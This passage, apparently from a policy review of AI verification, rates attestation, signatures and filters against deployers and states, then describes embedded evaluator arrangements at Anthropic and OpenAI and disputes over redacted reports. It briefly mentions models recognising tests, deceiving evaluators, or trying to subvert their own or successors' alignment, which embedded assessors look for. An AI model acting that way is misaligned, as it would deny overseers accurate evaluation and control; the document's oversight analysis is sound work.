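Nine of the 11 adequate ratings apply to deployers with few resources. At the middle level, only TEE attestation and signatures on reasoning and tool calls are still adequate. This favours cryptography, because a deployer can switch off a filter on its own system but cannot easily forge a signature. The rating for attestation assumes that the platforms will offer it.

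Ansari rates no method adequate against a state. Seventeen are rated inadequate because a state can run a model on its own computers, away from the platforms that do the metering and filtering. Attestation and signatures drop to partial because a state might compromise the keys behind them. Ansari also rates request limits partial, because a deployer must still use a platform to reach commercial scale. That seems generous, since a state running its own model doesn't need a platform's quota.

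The ratings are one expert's judgement. As a check, a second person rated seven of the twenty methods for readiness, giving five the same rating and the other two a rating one step more cautious. The conclusion about states does not depend on differences this small.

### What people inside a company can see

Someone with staff access can see some of what an attestation doesn't cover. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses risks from using the model inside the company before release, weaknesses in the company's procedures, and the possibility that the model recognises the test. An evaluator working inside the company can ask whether its monitors cover every internal use of the model, and what happens after an alarm.

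In October 2026 Anthropic began giving such access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), METR's team gets company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

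Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified.

These terms clearly improve on an earlier arrangement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither right, but the reviewers worked only from its internal risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

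In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's announcement, the assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. The six will look for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or their successors' during training, testing and internal use. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

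Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, a six-week on-site review of whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Reviewers will examine the quality of the tests themselves, which a signed score does not establish.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The agreements' fixed periods are also a limitation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter, and clear procedures for raising urgent concerns.

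An assessor can see far more than a chip can measure, but readers have to trust the assessor, whereas anyone can check a hardware signature. The need for trust became a practical problem in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This right was broader than the redaction categories announced three weeks earlier, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

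METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is more than most attestation reports offer. But they cannot judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions, and METR acknowledges that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. White (2026) summarised METR's main finding, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. White said the company broadly agreed with the report, but declined to give the committee the unredacted version because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that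 withholding it makes it hard for others to verify METR's work.
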